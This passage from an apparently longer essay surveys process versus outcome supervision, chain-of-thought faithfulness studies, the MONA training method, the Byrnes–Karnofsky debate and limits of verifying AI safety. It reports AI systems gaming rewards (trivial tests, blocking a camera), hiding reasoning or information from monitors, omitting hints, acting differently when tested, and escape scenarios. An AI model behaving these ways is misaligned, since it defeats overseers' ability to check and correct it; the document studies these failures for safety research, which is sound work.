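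The method needs a lot of computing power. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the amount by starting in the middle of the solution. If a model can still reach the right answer from there, the first mistake must come later. Otherwise, it is in the first half. Repeating this on the half that contains the mistake finds it among 16 steps with 4 rounds of attempts instead of 16.

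But these labels measure whether the model is likely to succeed from a given step, while an annotator judges whether the step is right. A weak model may fail to finish a solution that was going well, so a correct step gets a bad label. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that the opposite mistake, a good label for a wrong step, becomes more common in models that reflect on their work, because they often notice the error later and recover.

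In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team measured how much the source of the labels matters. They trained one step grader on estimated labels, one on labels from a language model that judged each step directly, and one on OpenAI's human labels. They then tested how well each grader found the first mistake in a solution. The score, out of 100, is high only if a grader both catches mistakes and accepts correct solutions. The grader trained on estimated labels scored 40.1, the one trained on the model's labels 46.5, and the one trained on human labels 56.5, even though the human dataset was less than a third as large as the others.

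The order reversed when the team used each grader to pick the best of eight solutions and checked only the final answers. The estimated labels then did best, at 65.9%, and the human labels did worst, at 64.9%. (None of the three beat taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%.) So a developer who compared the graders by final answers would have chosen the one that was worst at finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing step graders, known as process reward models, had drifted towards judging outcomes, with a large share of their lowest scores falling on the line that states the final answer.

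Jia and colleagues prove that if each step earns a reward equal to the change it makes in the expected final result, the behaviour that earns the most reward is the same as if only the final result counted. Such step rewards can make learning faster, but they don't change what the model is learning to achieve. By contrast, a human annotator who marks "2 days in a day" as wrong, regardless of the final answer, changes that goal.

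*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 survey, observes that estimated step labels remain "anchored to the final target". It also describes PRIME, which skips the separate labelling stage and derives step rewards directly from outcome labels. When a lab says it uses process rewards, it therefore matters where the labels came from.

### Grading whole proofs

Outcome checks don't work for proofs, because a proof problem often states the conclusion in advance and the reasoning is the whole task. DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning ten months after *DeepSeek-R1*. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning", and that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious holes.

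They began with a verifier, a language model that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its problems and gives it 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

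The face-mask problem recurred in the verifier, which could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. By that model's assessment, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

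The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. The proof's score made up 76% of the model's reward, and the quality of its self-assessment made up the other 24%. If the model writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect, it gets no reward, but if it describes the faults accurately, it can get 0.24. It therefore gets more reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and the most for fixing the mistake first.

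Given a lot of computing time to check and revise its proofs, the model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so errors the verifier missed didn't inflate the scores.

This is good evidence against the claim that learned graders are "inevitably" hacked. A grader can stay reliable if developers check its reasons and keep retraining it as the model it grades improves. In the last two rounds of training, however, automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. Even so, a mistake shared by the verifier and its checker could survive many rounds. Work on such graders has continued. *ProofVerifier* (2026), for example,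 presents a framework for checking proofs in ordinary language.

Whole-proof grading has features of both outcome and process supervision. The model gets one score at the end, as in outcome supervision, but the score is for the reasoning itself. How the model found the proof doesn't affect the score, and that process may have looked nothing like the finished version.

### Whether the written steps are the process

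All of these methods grade text, but most of the reasoning may happen in the model's activations. Uesato and colleagues warned about this, especially where a model might deceive. Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested the faithfulness of chains of thought by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. For example, a question might mention that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model changes its answer to A when it sees the hint, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint just to be brief.

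Anthropic's researchers hoped that outcome training on tasks that need more reasoning would make a model more likely to write down everything relevant, since it would rely more on its written reasoning. The gains were modest and soon levelled off. When reinforcement learning trained a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on a larger sample of 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that gave a user's or expert's opinion (53.9%).

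These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on which text the tester reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates the reasoning a model writes first from the answer it then gives the user. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning referred to the hint and the answer did not. In only 11.8%, neither referred to it. Someone who monitors the reasoning would therefore often see references to the hint that a user who sees only the answer would miss. But the count relied on keywords, so a model that mentioned the hint only to dismiss it would still be counted as open about it.

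Researchers also disagree about what a missing hint means. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), from Oxford, argues that people shouldn't treat written reasoning as an explanation of the model, and estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought do. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that any short account of a huge parallel computation has to leave things out, so a missing hint may show that the account is incomplete rather than false. This is fair, and people's explanations leave things out too, but it is less reassuring for safety because an overseer mostly wants to know about the things a model would leave out.

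The stronger reply is that hint tests use the wrong kind of task. To produce each token, a standard transformer sends its activations through a fixed number of layers, and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down as text. A model can use a professor's hint within one pass, so its written reasoning may play no part in the answer. But a calculation that needs more sequential steps than the network has layers must go through the text.

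Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by making hints more complex, so that a model needed several steps to get the answer from them. Models that had silently used simple hints rarely used the complex ones without showing it in their reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that monitoring requires the text to contain enough for developers to notice what they are looking for, even if it omits some influences on an answer. METR's experiments suggested that the text might contain enough.

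By this argument, written steps are real components of the process, at least on hard tasks, because each line holds an intermediate result that later computation needs. Feedback on the steps then supervises part of the actual process, although nobody can read the computation that produces each line. This is less reassuring the more a model can do in a single pass. Today's models probably can't plan a long deception in one pass, but they might be able to choose the answer that a grader will like. More capable models may also do more in each pass.

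People may also be unable to understand the written reasoning, even if the model needs it to reach its answer. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which was harmless, but Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed in 2023 that language models can learn to hide reasoning in ordinary-looking sentences. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

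## Rewarding steps a supervisor approves instead of their consequences

Grading written reasoning helps only as far as the writing reflects the computation behind it. Holden Karnofsky's proposal avoids this dependence because the supervisor judges what an AI suggests doing, before anyone does it, and can ignore how the AI arrived at the suggestion.

Karnofsky suggests training an AI this way because it leaves less to tamper with. *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* follows an imaginary company, Magma, that is about to build AI capable of transforming the world. If Magma rewards an AI for higher sales, the AI can earn reward by falsifying the sales records or deceiving customers, and Magma may never notice. An AI rewarded for a plan that looks good has nothing worth manipulating except the much simpler process in which "a human reads the plan and registers approval".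 Karnofsky lists such systems among the kinds of limited AI that might be safer than others but still capable enough to help with work such as improving cybersecurity.

### The training procedure

Byrnes worked this idea out as a procedure:

1. The AI thinks for up to some maximum time, cut off from the world. It can use a stored copy of the internet, but it can't send anything out or talk to anyone.
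2. It proposes a step, which is either something for a person to do or something a simple script could do at once, such as sending a particular email.
3. Usually the step goes ahead. Now and then, supervisors freeze the AI before the step happens, study the proposal, perhaps compare it with alternatives from the same AI, and score it.
4. The score trains only the thinking since the previous step.

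Suppose an AI designing cheaper lidar proposes an email that asks a supplier for a discount and mentions a competing offer that doesn't exist. If the supervisors audit the email, they may spot the lie and score it badly. If they don't audit it, the email goes out and may well get the discount, but no training follows, so the success doesn't make the AI more likely to lie next time. The AI is isolated only while it thinks. Between audits, a script can carry out each proposal immediately, so the AI can run a project without waiting for people.

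The procedure is meant to prevent a failure that starts when an AI does something slightly manipulative, or takes a little more access than it needs, and this happens to help with the task. Nobody notices, so training reinforces the behaviour, and the AI does it more boldly and skilfully until it can escape control. Byrnes agrees that the procedure prevents this. An AI might conceivably slip slightly out of its isolation by accident and score better because of what it finds outside, but he considers that far-fetched, or at least preventable with ordinary computer security. He sets aside the harder problem of an AI that behaves perfectly throughout training and then turns on its developers.

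### From ordinary reinforcement learning to MONA

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a formal version of the same idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes a model in situation s towards the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps. E means the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Consequences enter training through the part in brackets. Myopic optimisation sets γ to 0, which leaves only

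r(s, a)

An agent trained on this alone may be harmless but useless, because most worthwhile projects need steps that pay off later. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a second reward:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is again the immediate reward, and the second is approval, the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but that foresight has to come from the supervisor.

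In the MONA paper's coding task, the model writes tests and then a program to pass them, and the reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose the model's programs would pass 60% of thorough tests and 100% of trivial ones, and both sets of tests are correct. Without discounting (γ = 1), thorough tests lead to a total reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial tests to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on its own reward, which is 0.1 either way. This removes the incentive to write trivial tests, but the model has no incentive to write thorough ones unless the supervisor's approval depends on thoroughness.

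### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about when training gives an agent an incentive to control some part of the world. They use a diagram in which each situation, action and reward is a point, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action.

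In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects later situations, and all later rewards count towards it. The agent therefore has an incentive to control those situations and rewards, including the moments when somebody checks its work. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the current action, so the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

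Rewarding approved steps still gives the AI an incentive to mislead the approver. Byrnes expects the explanations that accompany an AI's proposals to become more elaborate over time, then subtly manipulative and, where supervisors can't check the facts, false. He accepts Karnofsky's answer that overselling a proposal isn't the kind of habit that leads to an AI out of control, and is much less bad than manipulating supervisors into helping the AI escape. This answer is reasonable as long as a single step can't do much harm, but it is less reassuring if the AI proposes running a program and misleads the supervisor about what the program does.

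The theorem also doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix headed "No Guarantees". An agent might complete the first half of a hack because that half looked good in itself, and then find the second half one step away. They also can't prove that training which looks further ahead always earns more reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with 91 points, the maximum, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. They argue, probably rightly, that an agent is much less likely to stumble on a long hack than to find one by optimising for it, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

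### The experiments

The coding experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that already programmed well. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They used 649 short Python problems for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of Gemini graded the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much they covered. The model then wrote a program, whose reward was the share of those tests it passed minus 0.002 per character. Ten runs used ordinary reinforcement learning and ten used MONA, with identical rewards.

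After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were writing better programs. By about step 500, the ordinary agent was cheating. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged, which saved the eight characters needed to call Python's sorting function, worth 0.016 in reward. Later it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a constant. The ordinary agents earned more measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.

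The MONA agents kept improving. In one comparison from midway through training, a MONA agent tested phrases of several words while an ordinary agent tested only single words, although the reward had no criterion for wider coverage. The MONA agent may have kept a habit the model already had, so the experiment is good evidence that MONA doesn't train such habits away, but weaker evidence that it can teach them.

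In a second language-model task, about loan applications, the model learned under ordinary training, but not under MONA, to pass forbidden information to its next step without a monitor detecting it.

A third experiment used a four-by-four grid world with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera that watches the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent gets 1 point for every box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for every move, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole unseen and then push in the first box too. Even if this takes 20 extra moves, the agent loses only 0.2 points for them and gains 1 for the second box.

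Here the researchers varied the training horizon, which is the number of steps ahead over which an agent was optimized. With accurate approval, an agent trained with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, as intended. Agents trained with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with short horizons often failed at the task and needed longer ones. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With very noisy approval, one-step agents hacked more than they did with no approval.

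MONA can correct an agent that has already discovered the trick, as well as keep agents from discovering it. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to do the task as intended in about as many steps as an agent needed to learn the task from scratch.

### Where the approval comes from

For the grid, the researchers computed the approval from a strategy they already knew to be right, an advantage no real supervisor has. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing this perfect approver with a learned one.

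For the comparison, Heath used the MONA team's released results instead of repeating the full training. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. With perfect approval, it hacked 0.0% of the time and did what they intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's learned approver combined two small statistical models, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. With the best version of this approver, the agent also never hacked, but it mostly failed at the task, doing what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

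This result is weak evidence about learned approvers in general, because the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, this agent might have learned the task or learned to block the camera.

Safety also depends on how much the approver relies on results. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. In the safest, the supervisor asks whether an action would help her finish the task herself, but this rules out any plan she couldn't carry out. She could instead predict how useful the action will be if the AI continues, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right choice. She could also consult better forecasters, such as traders in a prediction market, but they might foresee that a trick will score well and bid the action up without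 anyone mentioning that it is a trick. In the option that relies most on results, the supervisor lets the AI carry out the whole plan and approves it according to the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested one option in between. They had a frozen model finish the task after each proposed step and used the result as the approval. Hacking returned because the agent in training learned to steer the frozen model.

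### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. A chatbot can win immediate approval by flattering its user. In the coding task, a program could recognise each test and return the expected answer from a list. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts simple grid worlds for language models, concludes that hacking is a structural consequence of capable models optimising imperfect stand-ins for the intended goal, and that the standard fixes to exploration and credit assignment may not be enough. MONA changes credit assignment in a less standard way, but the warning applies to it too because a supervisor's approval is also an imperfect stand-in.

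Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are often easier to catch. A single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine the check than a long sequence does, and designers can shrink the steps until they can judge each one accurately. The researchers call this a pragmatic argument and recommend combining MONA with methods that help people judge better. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among several measures for AI agents, including rewards for individual uses of tools.

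Farquhar and colleagues' case for MONA is most convincing where a developer would otherwise train against a monitor. Suppose an AI that earns reward for making money discovers that it can email people ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If ordinary training penalized the AI each time this happened, the AI could learn to compress the code until the scanner missed it. Under MONA, the AI gains nothing by compressing the code, because compression doesn't make the plan look better to the supervisor, even if she has never thought about it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a weak monitor in ordinary training to a weak antibiotic, which breeds resistant bacteria. However, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

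### Goals that nobody rewarded

Byrnes was more worried about goal misgeneralisation, in which a model pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations. If the lidar AI brainstorms for an hour before each proposal, training rewards whatever thinking leads to a well-scored proposal. That includes setting subgoals, inventing new strategies, noticing its own confusion and working out how the audit will go, all of which an AI would also need to do to plan an escape.

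The AI would also need a motive, and Byrnes thinks training could create one by accident. The supervisor's opinion of a proposal depends partly on what she expects to happen next, so an AI that predicts her opinion well will also have expectations about the future. If it comes to care how the project turns out, this will usually help it write proposals she likes, so training will reinforce the caring too. Training would correct an AI that gave up approval now for some later benefit, but there is nothing to correct as long as pursuing the outcome it cares about also earns approval. The two goals might first conflict when the AI sees a real opportunity to escape, and by then a correction would come too late. Byrnes adds that if several motives predict the rewards equally well, the first one that emerges in training tends to persist.

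Karnofsky replied that such a problem "seems noticeably less likely" than one caused by rewarding an AI for unintended outcomes. He gave significant weight to the possibility that it never arises under process-based training. Byrnes suspected that this optimism came mainly from a separate assumption that the AI would learn almost entirely by imitating human text, with very little reinforcement learning. Such an AI would probably plan only in ways and for ends that are typical of people, which don't include overthrowing humanity. Byrnes mostly accepted that argument but doubted that an AI trained this way could transform the world. He also thought that supervisor approval contributed little to its safety, and that rewarding long stretches of unreadable brainstorming might even make it less safe.

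Later developments support Byrnes's view on the amount of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's developers relied on it heavily, and o3 sided more with its grader as such training went on. But Byrnes had in mind an AI that learns more like a human brain than like a language model, and he warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models. He also didn't show that training on approval makes misgeneralisation more likely than training on results does. Karnofsky suggested that it might make it less likely. Byrnes accepted that this was possible, but rephrased it as "however bad process-based supervision is, outcome-based supervision is even worse". That is a good reason to prefer training on approval, but it doesn't show that the resulting AI can be trusted.

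### What the supervisor can't see

Byrnes felt more strongly about the loss of capability, which he thought could be so severe that the AI "just plain can't do anything of significance". He compared the AI to a very strange employee. Even someone who doesn't care about her company cares a little about next week's meeting with her boss. The AI this training aims for would write every email as if the world were about to end and only the boss's opinion of that email mattered.

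An AI rewarded for approved steps advances the project only if the supervisor can tell which steps advance it. Suppose the AI is designing an airplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but a supervisor who hasn't followed the design can't know that. She has to prefer it to a thousand or a million similar questions that would achieve nothing, not just confirm that it is sensible. Byrnes thinks she might have to redo much of the project herself to do this.

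Steps that gather information are even harder for a supervisor to judge. The lidar AI might say that it is unsure about a laser safety rule and ask to buy the official standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile if the AI is unsure, but it may already know the rule and have learned that such requests score well. The supervisor can check whether she would be unsure, but that doesn't tell her whether the AI is.

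Some good actions also look bad in advance. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in their second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only later that it was brilliant. A supervisor who had to approve each move beforehand would probably have scored it badly. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move "difficult, if not impossible".

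The MONA paper defends the sacrifice by pointing out that Go has a perfect measure of success, so a strange strategy that wins is a good one. With an imperfect measure, a strange strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the measure, and people often can't tell which. MONA gives up both kinds, which would be a poor trade for proving theorems, where a computer can check the result, but a better one for running a company, where success is hard to measure and mistakes can be hard to undo.

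Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can surpass its supervisor. If the approval for each action equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards, the trained agent will earn at least as much as the expert. This is because at every step it can choose the action that her estimates rate highest, including actions she wouldn't have thought of. But the proof requires the estimates to be right, and Byrnes's point about the bolts is that the supervisor won't know enough to estimate accurately. More thorough audits, with help from other AI systems, would reduce the problem. Letting the AI explain its proposals would too, but it would also give the AI more opportunities to mislead. The experiments so far can't show how much performance would suffer in a long project, because their tasks were so small that the approver had little context to miss.

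### The length of a step

Developers could also make the AI safer by limiting how much it thinks before each proposal. Byrnes says he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal if each step involved only a small amount of hidden computation, but he would then doubt that the AI could do much useful work. He worries more about an hour of brainstorming with a giant scratchpad than about one pass through GPT-4, and less still about one pass through the older, weaker GPT-2, but he doesn't know where the danger begins.

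Farquhar and colleagues face the same difficulty. They want each step to be safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm, but they expect that for a strongly superhuman system this limit may be tight and hard to determine. In a version of the grid world where blocking the camera took up to three boxes instead of one, the agent could be trained to look further ahead before hacking appeared. More complicated hacks therefore allow longer steps, but outside a toy world nobody knows in advance how complicated the simplest hack is.

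### The same network, trained on approval

To apply MONA to a neural network, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and then run the usual updates. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update becomes

θ ← θ + η · (rᴵ + rᴬ) · ∇ log π(a)

Rewarding approved steps changes only the reward. Training still fits the weights end to end, now to earn the supervisor's approval, and the network's internal structure is just as opaque. For example, approving the fathom network's answers would not convert the number between its layers to yards.

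Several of Byrnes's objections are about that structure. The supervisor never sees the computation that determines whether the lidar AI is really unsure about laser safety, or whether it has come to care about what happens after its next proposal. Byrnes notes that good interpretability tools could check directly whether the AI is unsure. As for what the AI cares about, he would rather intervene on its motivations themselves, an approach Karnofsky calls "internals-based training", and he doesn't think training on approval makes this easier.

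Karnofsky also saw a risk in training on internal states. Rewarding an AI whenever its internal states look honest may teach it to disguise them. He thought interpretability tools could be much more informative if companies used them only for testing. An AI that has never been penalised for its internal states has not been trained to hide them, though one capable enough to anticipate the test might do so anyway.

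## What a safety guarantee has to state

If an interpretability tool showed that the lidar AI really was unsure about laser safety, its developers would learn something about one AI at one moment. A guarantee also has to cover cases nobody has looked at, so it must state exactly which cases those are and what will be true in them. People often leave some of this out when they call a system "verified".

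### The parts of a guarantee

A complete guarantee states a property that someone can check, a set of inputs, whether the property holds for all of those inputs or only a share of them, the arithmetic the computer uses to run the network, and an argument that connects the network's outputs to effects in the world.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, work out most of these for one narrow risk, a language model that reveals a secret. They write M(p; r) for the model's reply to a prompt p, where r is a string of random bits that settles any random choices between words. A small program J returns 1 if a reply counts as a leak and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that a prompt causes a leak is then

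q(p) = Pr[J(M(p; r)) = 1]

and the guarantee is that q(p) ≤ τ for every prompt p in a set D. Here J defines the property, D is the set of inputs and τ is the risk that people will accept for any one prompt. If τ is 0, no prompt in D can ever produce a leak.

M has to be the network as the computer actually runs it, because running prompts in groups can change whether a model leaks a secret. Feng and Stiller taught two open language models made-up 16-character secrets, then trained the models to refuse to reveal them. For each secret, they tried all 4,096 prompts that could be made by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user claims to have. When they ran the prompts one at a time, 30 of the 48 pairs of secret and model leaked on at least one prompt. When they ran the same prompts in groups of eight, 31 did. The additional pair leaked on a single prompt,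 and only when that prompt ran in a group.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the 16-bit format that broke the shortest-path network, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding two 1s one at a time leaves the total at 2,048. Adding the 1s together first gives 2,050. A proof therefore has to specify the order of the additions or hold for every order.

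The formula covers only the text of the model's replies. If the secret is a door code, someone still has to argue that burglars can't get into the building as long as the replies never contain the code.

### Weaker kinds of evidence

Suppose a tester picks 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random and none of them leaks. The test result is only that those 256 prompts didn't leak on that occasion. A statistical bound goes further. If w of the prompts leak, the probability of missing all of them is

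C(4096 − w, 256) / C(4096, 256)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one leaking prompt, the tester misses it 94% of the time. With 46, the tester still misses them all slightly more than 5% of the time, so a clean sample can't rule out 46 leaking prompts at the usual 95% confidence. For the 30 pairs that did leak, Feng and Stiller calculate that such a sample would miss every leak 41% of the time on average. To have a 95% chance of catching a single leaking prompt, a tester would need to try 3,892 of the 4,096.

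A statistical bound, unlike a correct proof, can also be wrong because the sample was unlucky. But a proof that covers only some of the inputs is, like a statistical bound, little help against an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. Even with a proof that 99% of prompts are harmless, he may be able to search for the other 1%.

Someone might find a plausible explanation for a network's refusals, such as a part that recognises requests for the secret and triggers a refusal. This explanation is a reason to expect refusals on untested prompts, which test results alone don't provide. But it may leave out another route by which the secret can reach the output. It becomes a guarantee only if someone proves that whatever it leaves out can't change the result.

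### A classifier and an assistant

"This classifier's answer does not change under small input changes" is easy to make exact. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, defines a similar property, that no input within a distance ε of any given input leads to a catastrophic output. For a classifier f, the usual version is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d measures how far apart two inputs are. For the digit reader, d could be the largest change in any one pixel, and ε could be 0.01.

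This property can't hold around every possible picture x. If someone gradually turns a 1 into a 7, the answer has to change somewhere, and two almost identical pictures on either side of that point get different answers. So people prove the property around particular pictures instead. Even there, it doesn't guarantee that the answers are right, because a network that misreads a smudged 7 as a 1 can keep making that mistake under every small change.

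"This assistant will not deceive its user" sounds like a claim of the same kind, but most of its parts are missing:

| Part | The classifier | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Property | f(x′) = f(x) | No test that a program could apply |
| Inputs | All pictures within 0.01 per pixel of 1,000 listed pictures | All conversations, including any web pages and files the assistant reads |
| All or a share | All | Unstated, and a tiny share of a billion conversations is still a lot of people |
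| Arithmetic | 32-bit numbers, added in a fixed order | The same, plus random choices between words |
| Effects in the world | A bank must show that stable readings help to prevent wrong payments | The property is itself about an effect, the user's false belief |

The most serious gap is the missing property: nobody has a definition of deception that a computer could check against a network's weights. Formal definitions do exist. In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed that an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it doesn't itself believe. To apply this to a network, someone would have to define which activations amount to a belief or an intention, and also predict what the user will come to believe. For example, "I ran the tests" may be honest or misleading, depending on whether the tests failed and what the user wanted to know.

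Broader claims are even harder to specify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that if people don't fix what they intend in advance, they can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards. It also describes an AI that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind. The help is harmless today, but it could be dangerous if a new pathogen relies on a similar interaction. The network and its output are identical in both cases, so no property of the network alone can distinguish the harmless case from the dangerous one.

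Großmann concludes that alignment isn't a property of a model that anyone can verify. This seems right for alignment with human values in general. But he accepts that people can specify narrower targets, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. A guarantee about such a target doesn't require an agreed theory of human values.

Some narrow guarantees require almost no knowledge of the network. Once J exists, developers can add a filter that replaces any reply J flags with a standard refusal. Feng and Stiller note that this prevents such leaks whatever the model does, provided that the filter itself works. But it blocks only the leaks that J detects. In their experiments, J checked for the secret itself and one common encoding of it, so it would not have flagged a reply that spelled the secret backwards.

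Analysing the network is therefore most useful for properties that a program can't check from one output. Stability under small changes to the input is one such property, because checking it requires comparing the answers to many inputs. Deception is another, but nobody has yet defined it in a form that an analysis could use.

### Models that agree on every test

Even with an exact property, behaviour alone can't settle whether a model has it everywhere. Compare the fathom network with a version that has one extra neuron:

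y = 6x

y = 6x + relu(x − 100)

The two networks agree on every depth up to 100 fathoms. At 200 fathoms, the first correctly gives 1,200 feet and the other gives 1,300. A tester who tries only depths up to 100 fathoms will find no difference, however many tests they run.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind about AI systems that may detect signs of being tested. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, that the models under consideration can respond to signs of a test, and that two of these models behave identically in every tested interaction but differently somewhere else. Under these assumptions, no method that relies only on the test results can tell those two models apart better than guessing.

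The probability of any recorded conversation depends on how likely the evaluator's messages are, how likely the model's replies are, and which signs of a test the model detects. These are the same for both models, so both produce every possible record with the same probability.

The assumption that two such models exist already contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as illustrative rather than as a universal impossibility. But the assumption is easy to satisfy, since a single extra neuron was enough for the fathom network. That network also shows that the problem can arise even when a model doesn't recognise tests. Further testing is less useful when the model does recognise them. Testing at greater depths would expose the faulty fathom network, but a model that behaves well whenever something looks like a test can pass any number of recognisable tests.

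Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another has learned to follow the guardrails and blunders without them. A third treats missing guardrails as a sign that it can take a risky shortcut. The tests don't distinguish these agents, although only the first is safe and the other two would need different remedies. Using only ordinary supervised training, he also taught a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly marked a test and to behave differently otherwise.

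He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can change between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any kind of action, and I is how much information the model has about which situation it is in. If I is 0, behaviour in the two situations is the same on average, which is a good argument for making tests realistic. But the limit loosens quickly, and an I of only 0.01 allows a difference of 14 percentage points. Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare trigger, as the 256 prompts did.

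*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) applies this kind of argument to regulation. The position paper compares 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that outside testers have. In all seven cases it examines most closely, testers had too little access to verify at least some of the claims the instrument calls for. The paper rates California's SB-53 worst. That law kept an earlier bill's focus on catastrophic risk but dropped its requirement for outside safety checks. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that these ratings are partly judgments, because someone has to decide how much access testers should be expected to get.

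They consider behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a model has some capability and to put bounds on bias or robustness, but not to show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. They also judge interpretability "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". They are right to treat presence and absence differently, since one success proves that a model can do something, while no number of failures proves that it can't. But they are too generous about robustness, because tests can support a claim about a share of typical inputs but not about every small change to a picture.

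In principle, access to the weights removes this obstacle. Anyone who reads the formulas for the two fathom networks can see the extra neuron. More generally, the weights, the arithmetic and the rule for choosing words together determine what a model will do with every input, including inputs nobody has tried, but working out what it will do still takes time and computation.

### What a computer can check

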